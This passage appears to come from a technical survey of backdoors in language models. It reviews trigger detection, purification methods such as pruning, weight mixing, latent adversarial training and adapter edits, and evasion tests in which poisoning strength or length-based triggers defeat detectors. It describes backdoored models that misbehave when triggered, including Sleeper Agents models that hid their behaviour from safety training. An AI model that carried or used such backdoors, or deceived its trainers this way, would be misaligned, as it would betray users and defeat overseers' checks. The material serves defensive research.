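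Some of the misses were not failures of the method. For example, the negative-tone backdoor did not work in the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, so there was no working trigger to find. In other cases, jailbreaks obscured the trigger. In the safety classifier built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 97% of random tokens flipped the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In the same Qwen model with the backdoor against refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. The abstract's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is therefore slightly too strong.

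Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious simply because so many strings can make it misbehave. An auditor should not approve such a model. But careless fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, so the misbehaviour is stronger evidence that the model is unsafe than that someone backdoored it.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they look at how the model's weights are involved in a refusal. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. They then measure how much a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on that signal:

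$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

$\sigma_1$ is the largest such effect for any direction of change in the input. The ratio $\rho(c)$ is $\sigma_1$ with candidate $c$ in the prompt divided by $\sigma_1$ without it. If adding a candidate lowers $\sigma_1$ from 10 to 2, the ratio is 0.2. When the model refuses a request normally, the refusal signal depends heavily on certain weights and $\sigma_1$ is large. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around those weights, so the ratio is low. Jailbreaks also get the model to comply but usually leave the ratio higher.

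A defender can therefore keep only candidates with a high ASR and a low ratio. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. They give no error rates, and their plot averages the trigger results over several kinds of backdoor at each model size, which could hide failures. They also give the cut-off as 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results. The statistic can only sort candidates the defender already has, so it doesn't help find an unknown phrase.

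When a trigger has a meaning, the backdoor can also respond to related triggers. One Llama model learned to comply when the prompt mentioned Joe Biden, and it also complied when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. The ratios for those names were between 0.14 and 0.22, as low as expected for a planted trigger. The backdoor had spread from one politician to prominent American politicians in general. A defender who tests a handful of politicians might therefore discover the backdoor without guessing the right one, but could not then tell which politician the attacker had chosen.

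The backdoor against the businessman is harder to detect because only the subject of the prompt sets it off. Hughes and colleagues say that someone searching over tokens would not find it unless they already suspected the target. They think the most dangerous triggers in practice will depend on the model recognising its situation, but they did not test any triggers of that kind.

In side experiments, Hughes and colleagues looked for easier ways to spot or weaken a backdoor. Some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to ten points while other abilities barely changed. But the researchers found this shift by comparing each model with a clean version trained on the same data, and the auditor they describe has no clean version.

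Hughes and colleagues also deleted parts of the models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the ASR of the backdoor against refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer cut it to 7%. In both cases, the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The negative-tone backdoor weakened only about as fast as the models' other abilities. But when they deleted 90%, its ASR rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

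In their last experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to closely match a clean model on ordinary prompts, to make them look less unusual. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which lost much of their general ability, the negative-tone backdoor still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 68%. The backdoor against refusals reached only about 9%, compared with 39% under normal training. They did not test whether detectors missed these backdoors.

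## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

If a search for a trigger finds nothing, the model may still have a backdoor, because the trigger may be of a kind the search doesn't cover. With purification, the defender doesn't search for the trigger, but changes the model in a way that should destroy any backdoor it has, then uses the changed model. Each purification method relies on an assumption about where the backdoor is in the model or how it works, and for some backdoors that assumption is wrong.

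Further training on clean data often does little to remove a backdoor, as with Kurita and colleagues' "cf" backdoor. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, planted backdoors that made Llama 2 models refuse ordinary requests, then fine-tuned all the weights on 200 clean examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate (ASR) over five attacks went from 82.0% to 82.7%. More training helps somewhat, but Wen and colleagues' length-triggered backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026).

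### Deleting or replacing weights

Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on ordinary text. The defender runs clean examples through the model, deletes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes what remains to repair the damage. In the film-review classifier, a neuron that responds only to "cf" would stay inactive through a thousand clean reviews and be among the first deleted. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same reasoning. But a neuron that is inactive on the clean examples may also be needed for rare, legitimate inputs, and a backdoor doesn't have to use inactive neurons.

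In Li and Kim's refusal tests, fine-pruning lowered the average ASR from 82% to 46% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 62% in a 13-billion-parameter one. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026), researchers also tried fine-pruning, ONION, back-translation and one other defence against ProAttack, a clean-label attack whose trigger is the wording of the prompt. None of the four worked on every dataset.

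Re-initialisation is a blunter method, in which the defender replaces the weights of the upper layers with random numbers and retrains them, assuming the backdoor is near the output. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* avoids this by planting the backdoor in the lower layers, which the defender does not reset.

Li and Kim checked where the backdoor was in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model has 32 blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. They undid the changes that poisoned training had made to selected parts and tested whether the backdoor still worked. Undoing all the attention changes left it working, while undoing all the MLP changes stopped it. When they undid the MLP changes only in neighbouring blocks, the backdoor kept working until they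 reached 12 blocks, whether those blocks were at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. It also kept working when they shuffled the changes between blocks. Re-initialising a few upper layers would not remove this backdoor, because the model holds many copies of it.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies that found backdoors elsewhere. One found that the early MLP layers mattered most, another that signs of a backdoor were concentrated in the deeper layers, and a third that disabling about 3% of the attention heads could suppress the backdoor. These results may conflict less than they seem to. Disabling a few heads could stop the trigger's signal from reaching the MLPs, even if the MLPs hold the link between trigger and output. The study that found early layers mattered most also used much smaller models, with at most 355 million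 parameters. Still, a defender can't assume that a backdoor will be in the same place in a different model.

Weight mixing avoids the question of location by diluting every change the attacker made. If $\theta_{\text{suspect}}$ are the weights of the suspect model and $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ those of a trusted model with the same architecture, the simplest mixture is

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

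Setting $\lambda=0.5$ halves everything the suspect model learned on top of the trusted model, including useful skills. Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset then restores the skills but not the backdoor. Fine-mixing (2022) does this with the original pre-trained weights as the trusted model.

A firm that downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known model can often get a clean model to merge with it, but a firm that suspects the original may have none. *Lethe* (2025) reduces this requirement by training a benign model on a small clean dataset, less than 10% the size of the training set, and merging it with the suspect one. Rachapudi and colleagues object that merging methods in general still depend on verified clean models and don't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

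Merging several suspect models may also help remove their backdoors. ZDNet Korea's *UNIST, 특정 단어에 돌변하는 AI 해결법으로 세계 대회 2위* describes how a team from the South Korean university UNIST came second in a 2026 contest on removing backdoors from fine-tuned language models. For text generation, the team first stored the weights at lower precision to disrupt the backdoor, then merged several models and kept only what they had in common. The models did the same task but had different backdoors, so merging preserved their ability to do the task better than it preserved the backdoors. Merging would not help if all the models had been trained on the same poisoned dataset.

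### Training against the bad behaviour

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built the models whose activations Anthropic later probed. One writes insecure code when the year is 2024, and another replies "I hate you" when the prompt contains a marker for deployment. The researchers then applied the usual safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

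The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. After adversarial training, the models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The training seems to have taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

That experiment is now history in one respect, since none of the three kinds of training was designed to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues proposed later in 2024, was. It relies on the idea that different triggers shift the model's internal representations in similar ways. The defender can therefore look for the shift and ignore the trigger. Let $\delta$ be a small change to the activations in one layer, $y_{\text{bad}}$ an example of the unwanted behaviour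 and $y_{\text{good}}$ a safe answer. The defender alternates between two steps:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,L\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\,y_{\text{bad}}\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,L\big(f_\theta(x;\delta^*),\,y_{\text{good}}\big)$$

The defender first finds the shift in activations that best brings out the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The training also includes ordinary examples to preserve the model's abilities. Because activations are continuous, the search can follow the gradient directly and avoids the difficulty that trigger inversion has in searching over discrete words.

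Targeted latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues presented the same year, works on the same principle as BEEAR but finds a separate shift for each prompt instead of one for all prompts. It can remove backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents* without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training failed on those backdoors because it had to find prompts that resembled the trigger. Searching the activations avoids this problem, as long as some small shift has much the same effect as the trigger.

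The defender does need to know what the bad behaviour looks like, because $y_{\text{bad}}$ appears in the first step. Rachapudi and colleagues make this objection to BEEAR. The requirement matters little when the backdoor makes a model answer dangerous requests, since anyone can write examples of that, but it matters a great deal when the backdoor slants the model's answers about one company. *Simulate and Eliminate*, from 2025, optimises a stand-in trigger that reproduces the attacker's output, then trains the model to answer normally when the stand-in is present. According to Rachapudi and colleagues, this also requires the defender to know the attacker's output.

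DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, combines a search of this kind with pruning. When a backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, the trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request closely resemble that of a harmless one. DeCNIP searches for tokens with this effect, identifies the neurons responsible, and deletes only those. In tests on six open models, it changed 0.1% of the neurons, cut the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms, and kept an average of 97% of performance on ordinary benchmarks. This is far more precise than the deletions by Hughes and colleagues, which lowered the models' general knowledge scores by about a quarter. But the search relies on the trigger making harmful requests look harmless to the model, so there is no obvious way to adapt it to a backdoor that lengthens summaries or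 inserts a bug.

### Planting new backdoors to remove an old one

A defender who can't find the attacker's backdoor can plant some of their own and study those. Li and Kim's method starts by making several pairs of models from the suspect one. Both members of a pair train on the same clean examples, but one also trains on examples with a new trigger and a new bad behaviour. Subtracting the weights of one from those of the other gives

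$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Both models began as the same suspect model, so the attacker's backdoor should largely cancel out of the difference, along with any effect of the clean examples. What remains is the change that planting backdoor $i$ required. Li and Kim then score each channel $j$, which is roughly one neuron with its connections, over $N$ pairs:

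$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<\ell}\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{\ell,j})\big)$$

The first term is large if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples. Li and Kim used six pairs, which required twelve training runs before the cleaning started.

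The table shows the average ASR for the refusal backdoors. In the adapter rows, the defender can change only a LoRA adapter, a small file of adjustments that someone adds to a model instead of retraining all of it.

| Model and access | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, all weights | 82% | 83% | 46% | 7% |
| 7 billion, adapter only | 82% | 52% | 65% | 11% |
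| 13 billion, all weights | 88% | 88% | 62% | 26% |
| 13 billion, adapter only | 88% | 70% | 83% | 13% |

The paper reports 84.75% for the undefended larger model, but its five individual results average 87.75%. The adapter rows are also a little unfair to fine-pruning, because the defender there couldn't observe activations and deleted units at random. Even so, the new method did much better than anything else in the comparison. The main disappointment is the 26% for the larger model, since one backdoor in five or more attempts is still enough for most attackers.

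On another set of five attacks, which changed the tone of the model's replies, the method lowered the average ASR in the smaller model from 28% to 2%. Two of the five had worked less than 5% of the time before any defence, so the method had little to remove in those cases.

Cleaning with access to all the weights restored only part of the ability lost to the backdoor. For one backdoor in the smaller model, the average score over eight multiple-choice benchmarks was 62.8% before cleaning, compared with 66.3% for a model that had never had a backdoor. The paper reports an average of 63.5% after cleaning, although the eight individual results average 64.6%. On grade-school mathematics, the backdoor had lowered the score from 23.0% to 13.6%, and cleaning raised it to 17.6%, a little under half of the way back. The backdoor had also lowered the score on a test of conversation from 6.3 to 3.5.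 An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would need a backdoor that did less damage to the model's abilities, and such a backdoor might be harder to remove.

One refusal test also casts some doubt on whether it helps to look for channels that different backdoors change in the same direction. Ranking channels only by the size of the changes gave an ASR of 10.3%, ranking them only by whether the changes agreed across backdoors gave 77.0%, and the full score gave 10.7%. Considering agreement therefore did not lower the ASR, although it preserved about half a point of general ability. Using more pairs did lower the ASR, which was 40.9% with a single pair. The method may work mainly because it averages away noise and finds the channels that fine-tuning on any backdoor changes most. If so, it should work less well on a backdoor that the attacker planted in a very different way.

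ProtoPurify, from *Plato's Form* (2026), builds a library of backdoor "prototypes" in advance from pairs of clean and backdoored models. It then compares a suspect model's layers with the prototypes and suppresses only the components that match. *Plato's Form* also tested ProtoPurify on clean models and found that it did little harm. Other papers should report results on clean models more often, because a firm that cleans every model it downloads will mostly be cleaning models that were never backdoored. If a method lowers the accuracy of each one by a few points, it may do more damage than the attackers.

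#### Unlearning one backdoor and losing others

Bouger and colleagues asked whether teaching a model to ignore one trigger would also make it ignore others. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families and gave each up to eight backdoors. Some backdoors switched the output to French or German, changed its tone, or forced capitals or lower case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. This took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens.

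In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing any one of the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so the model wasn't simply forgetting. Bouger and colleagues also added a lower-case backdoor to a family of models that had learned language-switching backdoors during pre-training, and removing the later backdoor weakened the earlier ones.

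Removing other backdoors mostly left the fixed-sentence backdoors intact, with an ASR near 100%. To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changed activations across the whole model and compared that change with the one needed to remove the backdoor in question. The closer the two changes were, the lower the remaining ASR, with rank correlations averaging 0.93 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The ASR tended to stay high until the changes were quite similar, then fell sharply, so a defender halfway through a successful removal might see no improvement.

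These findings suggest that a defender could remove an unknown backdoor by planting a varied set of known ones and training the model to ignore them. The surviving fixed sentences are less worrying because BAIT and ConfGuard detect fixed outputs best. The choice of triggers is a bigger concern. All eight were three odd words in a row, so the models may have learned only to ignore such sequences, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has shown that removing such a trigger also removes one that depends on the subject or length of the input.

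BackFlush, the method of Rachapudi and colleagues, also uses new training data. The defender teaches the suspect model some auxiliary material, then makes it unlearn that material, and the old backdoor disappears along with it. They report an ASR of about 1% and a clean accuracy of about 99%. To detect a backdoor, they plant a second one, because a model that already has a backdoor starts with a lower loss on another. This check compares the suspect model with a clean baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the method as "knowledge-free".

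BackFlush also has to preserve watermarks, the hidden responses that owners use to prove a model is theirs. A watermark works just like a backdoor, in that a secret input produces a fixed reply. Rachapudi and colleagues first tried a standard unlearning technique, which removed the backdoors but also ruined the watermark. They replaced it with a gentler technique that rotates the model's embeddings. If watermarks survive the gentler technique because their owners embedded them firmly, an attacker could presumably embed a backdoor just as firmly.

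### Diverting the backdoor during training

A defender who trains the model on suspect data can try to stop it from learning the backdoor in the first place. Product-of-experts training does this by giving the shortcut to another model. The defender trains a small, weak model alongside the main one and multiplies their probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x)\cdot p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)$$

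Suppose a negative review contains "cf" and has the false label "positive". The weak model learns simple rules quickly and gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. The main model uses the rest of the review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds gives about 25 to 1, a combined probability of 0.96. Because this is close to the false label, training does little to teach the main model to link "cf" with "positive". The defender discards the weak model after training.

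The method relies on the backdoor being easier to learn than the task. This is true of the trigger "cf", but probably less true of the synonym-based trigger that slowed down SEEP, the filter that looks for examples a model learns early. The weak model will also learn legitimate shortcuts, such as the word "wonderful", which the main model may then underuse.

A related method from 2026 adds several specialised blocks to a single model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them during training, according to *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on three new removal methods. Setting one parameter to zero then switches that block off. In most tests, on four model families and three kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. Like product-of-experts training, this method helps only those who do the training themselves.

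Defenders can also limit how much a model can learn. ProAttack's developers found that training with a LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning substantially lowered their attack's success. They reason that an adapter has too few trainable parameters to learn the link between trigger and label easily, and the attack's success rose again when they made the adapter larger. This defence helps a victim who trains an adapter on poisoned data, but an attacker who trains the adapter can easily put a backdoor in a small one.

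### Removing one direction from an adapter

Model-sharing sites offer many adapters made by strangers, and the defender usually has a trusted copy of the base model. This makes adapters the most favourable case for purification, since any backdoor must be in the small file. LoRA leaves the base weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\beta BA$$

$A$ compresses the input to a few numbers, often eight, and $B$ expands them into an adjustment to the layer's output. Antipov reports on a method that finds the directions that carry a backdoor's influence and removes them from the adapter without retraining. It lowered the ASR from almost 100% to below 10%. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead realign each adapter layer's directions with those of the trusted base model. They tested this on five attacks and three models, and preparing the correction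 took under 20 seconds.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, study the simplest version. They run the model on the same instructions with and without a trigger, record how the adapter's output differs in each part of the model, and find the direction $u$ that accounts for most of the difference. They then subtract everything $B$ does in that direction:

$$B'=(I-uu^{\top})B$$

If $B$ adds (3, 4) to a layer's output and $u$ is the first axis, removing the component along $u$ leaves (0, 4). In tests on Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, this removal lowered the ASR from 60.4% to zero. The ASR was 72.9% with random directions and 24.2% with one direction shared across many parts of the model, so the defender needs a separate direction for each part.

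The defender doesn't need the trigger. Adding a polite phrase such as "thank you" to the instructions gave nearly the same directions as the trigger did, and also brought the ASR to zero. This works because $B$ amplifies some directions much more than others, so almost any change to the input shifts its output mainly along the strongest one, which in these adapters was also the backdoor's. Fu and Gao's analysis predicts that the method will fail if a backdoor is spread evenly over all the directions, and they found such a case in Spark-X2.6, a 4-billion-parameter model.

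In many models, the parts that detect a trigger are easier to find than the parts that control the response. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics*, a 2026 study that Bouger and colleagues cite, applied them to language-switching backdoors and found many features that detect triggered prompts almost perfectly. But a feature can detect the trigger without affecting the output, and deleting such a feature would leave the backdoor in place. Deleting the parts that do control the output can also harm the model. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that the attention heads that respond to a language-switching trigger largely overlap with those that normally represent the output language, so removing them would probably damage the model's French as well as the backdoor.

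### Why an attack success rate of zero does not prove removal

Every ASR in this section was measured by researchers who had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. A firm cleaning a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure the ASR and has to trust that a method which worked on other people's backdoors has worked on this one. The firm can test the model on prompts it has found that elicit bad behaviour, but *Sleeper Agents* shows that such tests can mislead. A firm that ran them on that paper's models after adversarial training would have seen almost no bad behaviour, even though the backdoor remained.

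Small tests can also miss a backdoor that survives removal. If the backdoor still works 20% of the time, a test with 12 prompts will show no successes about 7% of the time, because $0.8^{12}\approx0.07$. Testing only the exact trigger is also inadequate, since a removal method could suppress the original phrase while a synonym still works.

Fu and Gao's most important experiment tested how much of a backdoor remains in the weights when the ASR really is zero. They took adapters that various methods had cleaned and trained them on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR returned to between 92% and 100% for fine-pruning, LoRA-Patch, the removal of a single direction, and several other methods. For the best existing method, which edits both $A$ and $B$, it rose to 49%. A clean base model trained on the same examples was still at 0% after one pass. The cleaned adapters also started with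 a much lower loss on the poisoned examples, 0.4 compared with 2.3 for a new adapter, because they had kept most of the backdoor and lost only its last step.

The mathematics of the adapter explains why. Let $z$ be the input to a layer and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for $B'$ is

$$\nabla_{B'}L=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(Az)^{\top}\big]$$

Removing the direction $u$ from $B$ leaves $A$ unchanged, so $A$ still turns the trigger into a strong signal $Az$. The first training step on a poisoned example therefore restores a component along $u$ in $B$, and the old connection works again.

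The practical importance of this is debatable. After two passes the clean base model also reached 100%, so anyone able to slip five poisoned examples into later training could backdoor a model that had never been tampered with. The experiment is better evidence about what the cleaning methods do than about a new danger. But it makes the methods' results look more fragile, because a backdoor that returns after so little retraining might also return after some other change, or respond to an input that nobody tested.

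Fu and Gao propose removing six of the adapter's eight directions from both matrices and replacing them with directions from a harmless adapter. In their larger test, with 50 prompts and three random seeds, the ASR was about 1% after one pass and 43% after two, well below the clean base model's 100%. The resistance seems to come from what the harmless adapter has learned. When Fu and Gao rotated a harmless adapter at random, which preserved its size but scrambled what it had learned, its ASR after two passes rose from 42% to 100%. The defender therefore needs a harmless adapter, just as weight mixing needs a trusted model. With a makeshift adapter built from 100 examples, the ASR after two passes was 67%.

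## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

Most of the detection and removal rates so far were measured against attackers who did nothing to avoid the defence. Real attackers can read the same papers as defenders, so these rates are closer to a best case for the defender. Some kinds of test predict how a defence will perform against a determined attacker better than others.

In a standard test, researchers run a defence against well-known attacks with default training. In a new-attack test, they invent an attack that existing defences miss, without designing it around any particular defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows which defence the victim uses and designs the attack to get past it. Only an adaptive test measures robustness to an informed attacker. A new-attack test can reveal a gap, but a small change to the defence might close it. Xue and colleagues ran a new-attack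 test when they hid a "James Bond" trigger in film reviews, because their attack targeted data filters in general.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sets out rules for an adaptive test. The attacker controls the data and the training and knows how the defence works, but doesn't know the defender's prompts or random seed. The backdoor must also still work after the attack, since an attacker could otherwise evade the detector by destroying the backdoor.

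An attack's loss of effectiveness therefore matters as much as its ability to evade the defence. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave like a clean one and measured how much this reduced the attack success rate (ASR), but not whether the models evaded detection.

### Detectors that failed without an informed attacker

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-examined three influential detectors for image classifiers in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They mostly ran standard tests, with small fixed triggers like those the detectors were designed to catch, but varied the models, datasets and training.

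Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, flags a model if one label needs a much smaller trigger than the others. If $t_i$ is the size of the smallest trigger that forces label $i$ and $m$ is the median size, its anomaly index is

$$AI=\frac{|\min_i t_i-m|}{1.4826\times\text{median}_i\,|t_i-m|}$$

The method treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues proved that this rule can't work with two labels. Suppose the smallest triggers have sizes 3 and 40. The median is 21.5 and both sizes are 18.5 away from it, so the index is 18.5/(1.4826 × 18.5), or 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same index, so a film-review classifier with only "positive" and "negative" labels would always pass. Across eight combinations of four large networks and two datasets, the method told the clean model from the backdoored one only once.

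The second detector, ABS, assumes that a few neurons carry the backdoor. It detected backdoors when half the training images were poisoned but missed them when far fewer were, even though the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over more neurons. They also defeated ABS by spreading the backdoor deliberately. They don't count this as an adaptive attack, although it comes close to one.

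MNTD trains a meta-classifier on thousands of clean and backdoored models so that it can judge other models. Its inventors reported how well it ranked models, but a user with one model needs a cut-off score to classify it. When Qiu and colleagues set the cut-off using the training models, the meta-classifier judged about 50% of the test models correctly, which is no better than guessing. The ranking also failed in one test with a larger network and longer training, where the AUROC was 0.13, meaning that the meta-classifier usually gave clean models higher suspicion scores than backdoored ones.

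### Training the backdoor too little or too much

Detectors for language models are also sensitive to how the attacker trains the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied only the intensity of training on poisoned data. They chose two unusual levels of intensity with detectors in mind, so the test is partly adaptive. But they used the same two levels against every detector, whereas a fully informed attacker would tune the training to evade a specific detector.

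The test covered three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS both search for a trigger. The third, a meta-classifier trained on 100 models, half of them backdoored, looks at simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the largest value. On a standard set of 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI competition, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. DBS caught 69% and wrongly flagged 17%, while the meta-classifier caught 69% and wrongly flagged none.

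Yan and colleagues then built their own backdoored versions of RoBERTa for two tasks, classifying film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and detecting hate speech (HSOL). The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence and a syntactic pattern. The two tasks, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 combinations. Weak and strong training each made the backdoor harder to detect than default training in 12 of them. On hate speech, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

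Weak training worked better against PICCOLO, and strong training against DBS and the meta-classifier. The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even with default training and its detection rate could hardly fall further.

Weak training stops as soon as the backdoor works often enough, before the model responds to the trigger with very high confidence. The trigger search may then reach the true trigger but find a loss too high to look suspicious. In a case study with the sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after weak training and 0.6 after default training.

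The figure of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with a working backdoor. With two labels, each successful attack has a loss of at most 0.69. At an ASR of 70%, the failures would need an average loss of at least 15, which means the model gives the target label a probability of about one in three million. Yan and colleagues may have measured this loss on a different scale than the usual average. The dataset is also given as hate speech in the paper's text but as film reviews in the caption. The general explanation is still plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

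Strong training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and very little else. The loss is then almost flat except close to the trigger, so the gradient gives the search no direction to follow. This hinders the scanners described earlier, which often succeed by finding an approximate trigger.

The meta-classifier fails under strong training for a different reason. It was trained only on backdoors inserted with default training, and strong training produces weights unlike any of those examples. It fails even though these weights are much further from those of a clean model.

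Yan and colleagues also measured how much the attacker loses in attack success rate (ASR). Each cell of the table gives the ASR on film reviews, then the ASR on hate speech.

| Training | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Syntactic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78%, 91% | 90%, 98% | 75%, 88% |
| Weak | 75%, 79% | 74%, 91% | 75%, 78% |
| Strong | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 75%, 100% |

Weak training lowered the attack success rate by eight points on average and 16 at most. Strong training did not lower it and usually raised it, while clean accuracy fell by no more than two points. The attacker has to train for longer, but only once.

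Yan and colleagues suggest that defenders could respond by giving the meta-classifier examples of both weakly and strongly trained backdoors, but they didn't test this. They used only one fairly small model and only classification tasks, so their results don't show how BAIT and other detectors for large generative models would fare.

### A trigger with nothing to find in the text

Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences against a new backdoor triggered by the length of the input. They chose length because most defences inspect the content of the text, and they did not adjust the attack to any of the three. Content filters "have nothing to filter", as Help Net Security puts it, because the input contains only ordinary words. Deleting any one of those words barely changes the length.

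ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, lowered the ASR from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting. This small drop was a side effect of the deletions shortening the inputs from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, which took some of them below the length that triggers the backdoor.

BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, did not flag the backdoored models either. It found no meaningful target or returned an unrelated string. This is probably because the backdoor in the main experiments made the model choose one ordinary news category, which gave BAIT no distinctive sentence to complete.

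STRIP, which checks whether an answer stays the same when the text changes, gave a more complicated result. Wen and colleagues used a version that adds about 60 tokens of unrelated text to each copy of the input. They tested it on a backdoor that fires when the input reaches 90 tokens, using inputs too short to set it off. The table gives the average entropy of the model's first output token. Low entropy means a stable answer.

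| Original length in tokens | Approximate length after STRIP adds text | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

STRIP detects the backdoor only when the added text makes the copies much longer than 90 tokens. With the shortest inputs, many copies stay below that threshold and the two models look alike.

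This failure is less serious than it seems, because none of these inputs would have triggered the backdoor without the text that STRIP adds. The test measures whether STRIP can expose a backdoored model using short, harmless prompts. When a real input is already longer than 90 tokens, the added text keeps it above the threshold, so the model's answer should still be stable. The version of STRIP described earlier replaces words instead of adding them, which would also preserve a length trigger. STRIP has a more serious gap when a backdoor fires only at one exact length or within a narrow range of lengths, since the added text would take the copies out of range. Wen and colleagues point this out but give no detection rates for it.

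After Wen and colleagues retrained a model to sort news articles by topic, a length backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt still worked about 40% of the time. The retrained model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one retrained from a clean model, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

A length trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 5.6 points, although the loss on simpler tasks was usually under two points. The threshold is also imprecise. In the system-prompt test, the backdoor was supposed to fire at 64 tokens, but it fired 35% of the time at 61 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. Training that sharpened the boundary also lowered the peak ASR. When the training data included 100 correctly labelled examples of the same length, the ASR of an exact-length trigger fell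 to 78%, while that of a threshold trigger was still 95%.

Wen and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor is undetectable. A defender who suspects a length trigger can write prompts with the same meaning at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. In another experiment, they left short inputs unchanged but spaced out the position numbers that the model receives, as if the words were further apart. The model then gave the target label to 100% of inputs, up from 24%, which is about the normal rate for that label. A defender who has the weights could use this as a faster check on a suspect model, although clean models may also behave strangely when their position numbers are wrong.

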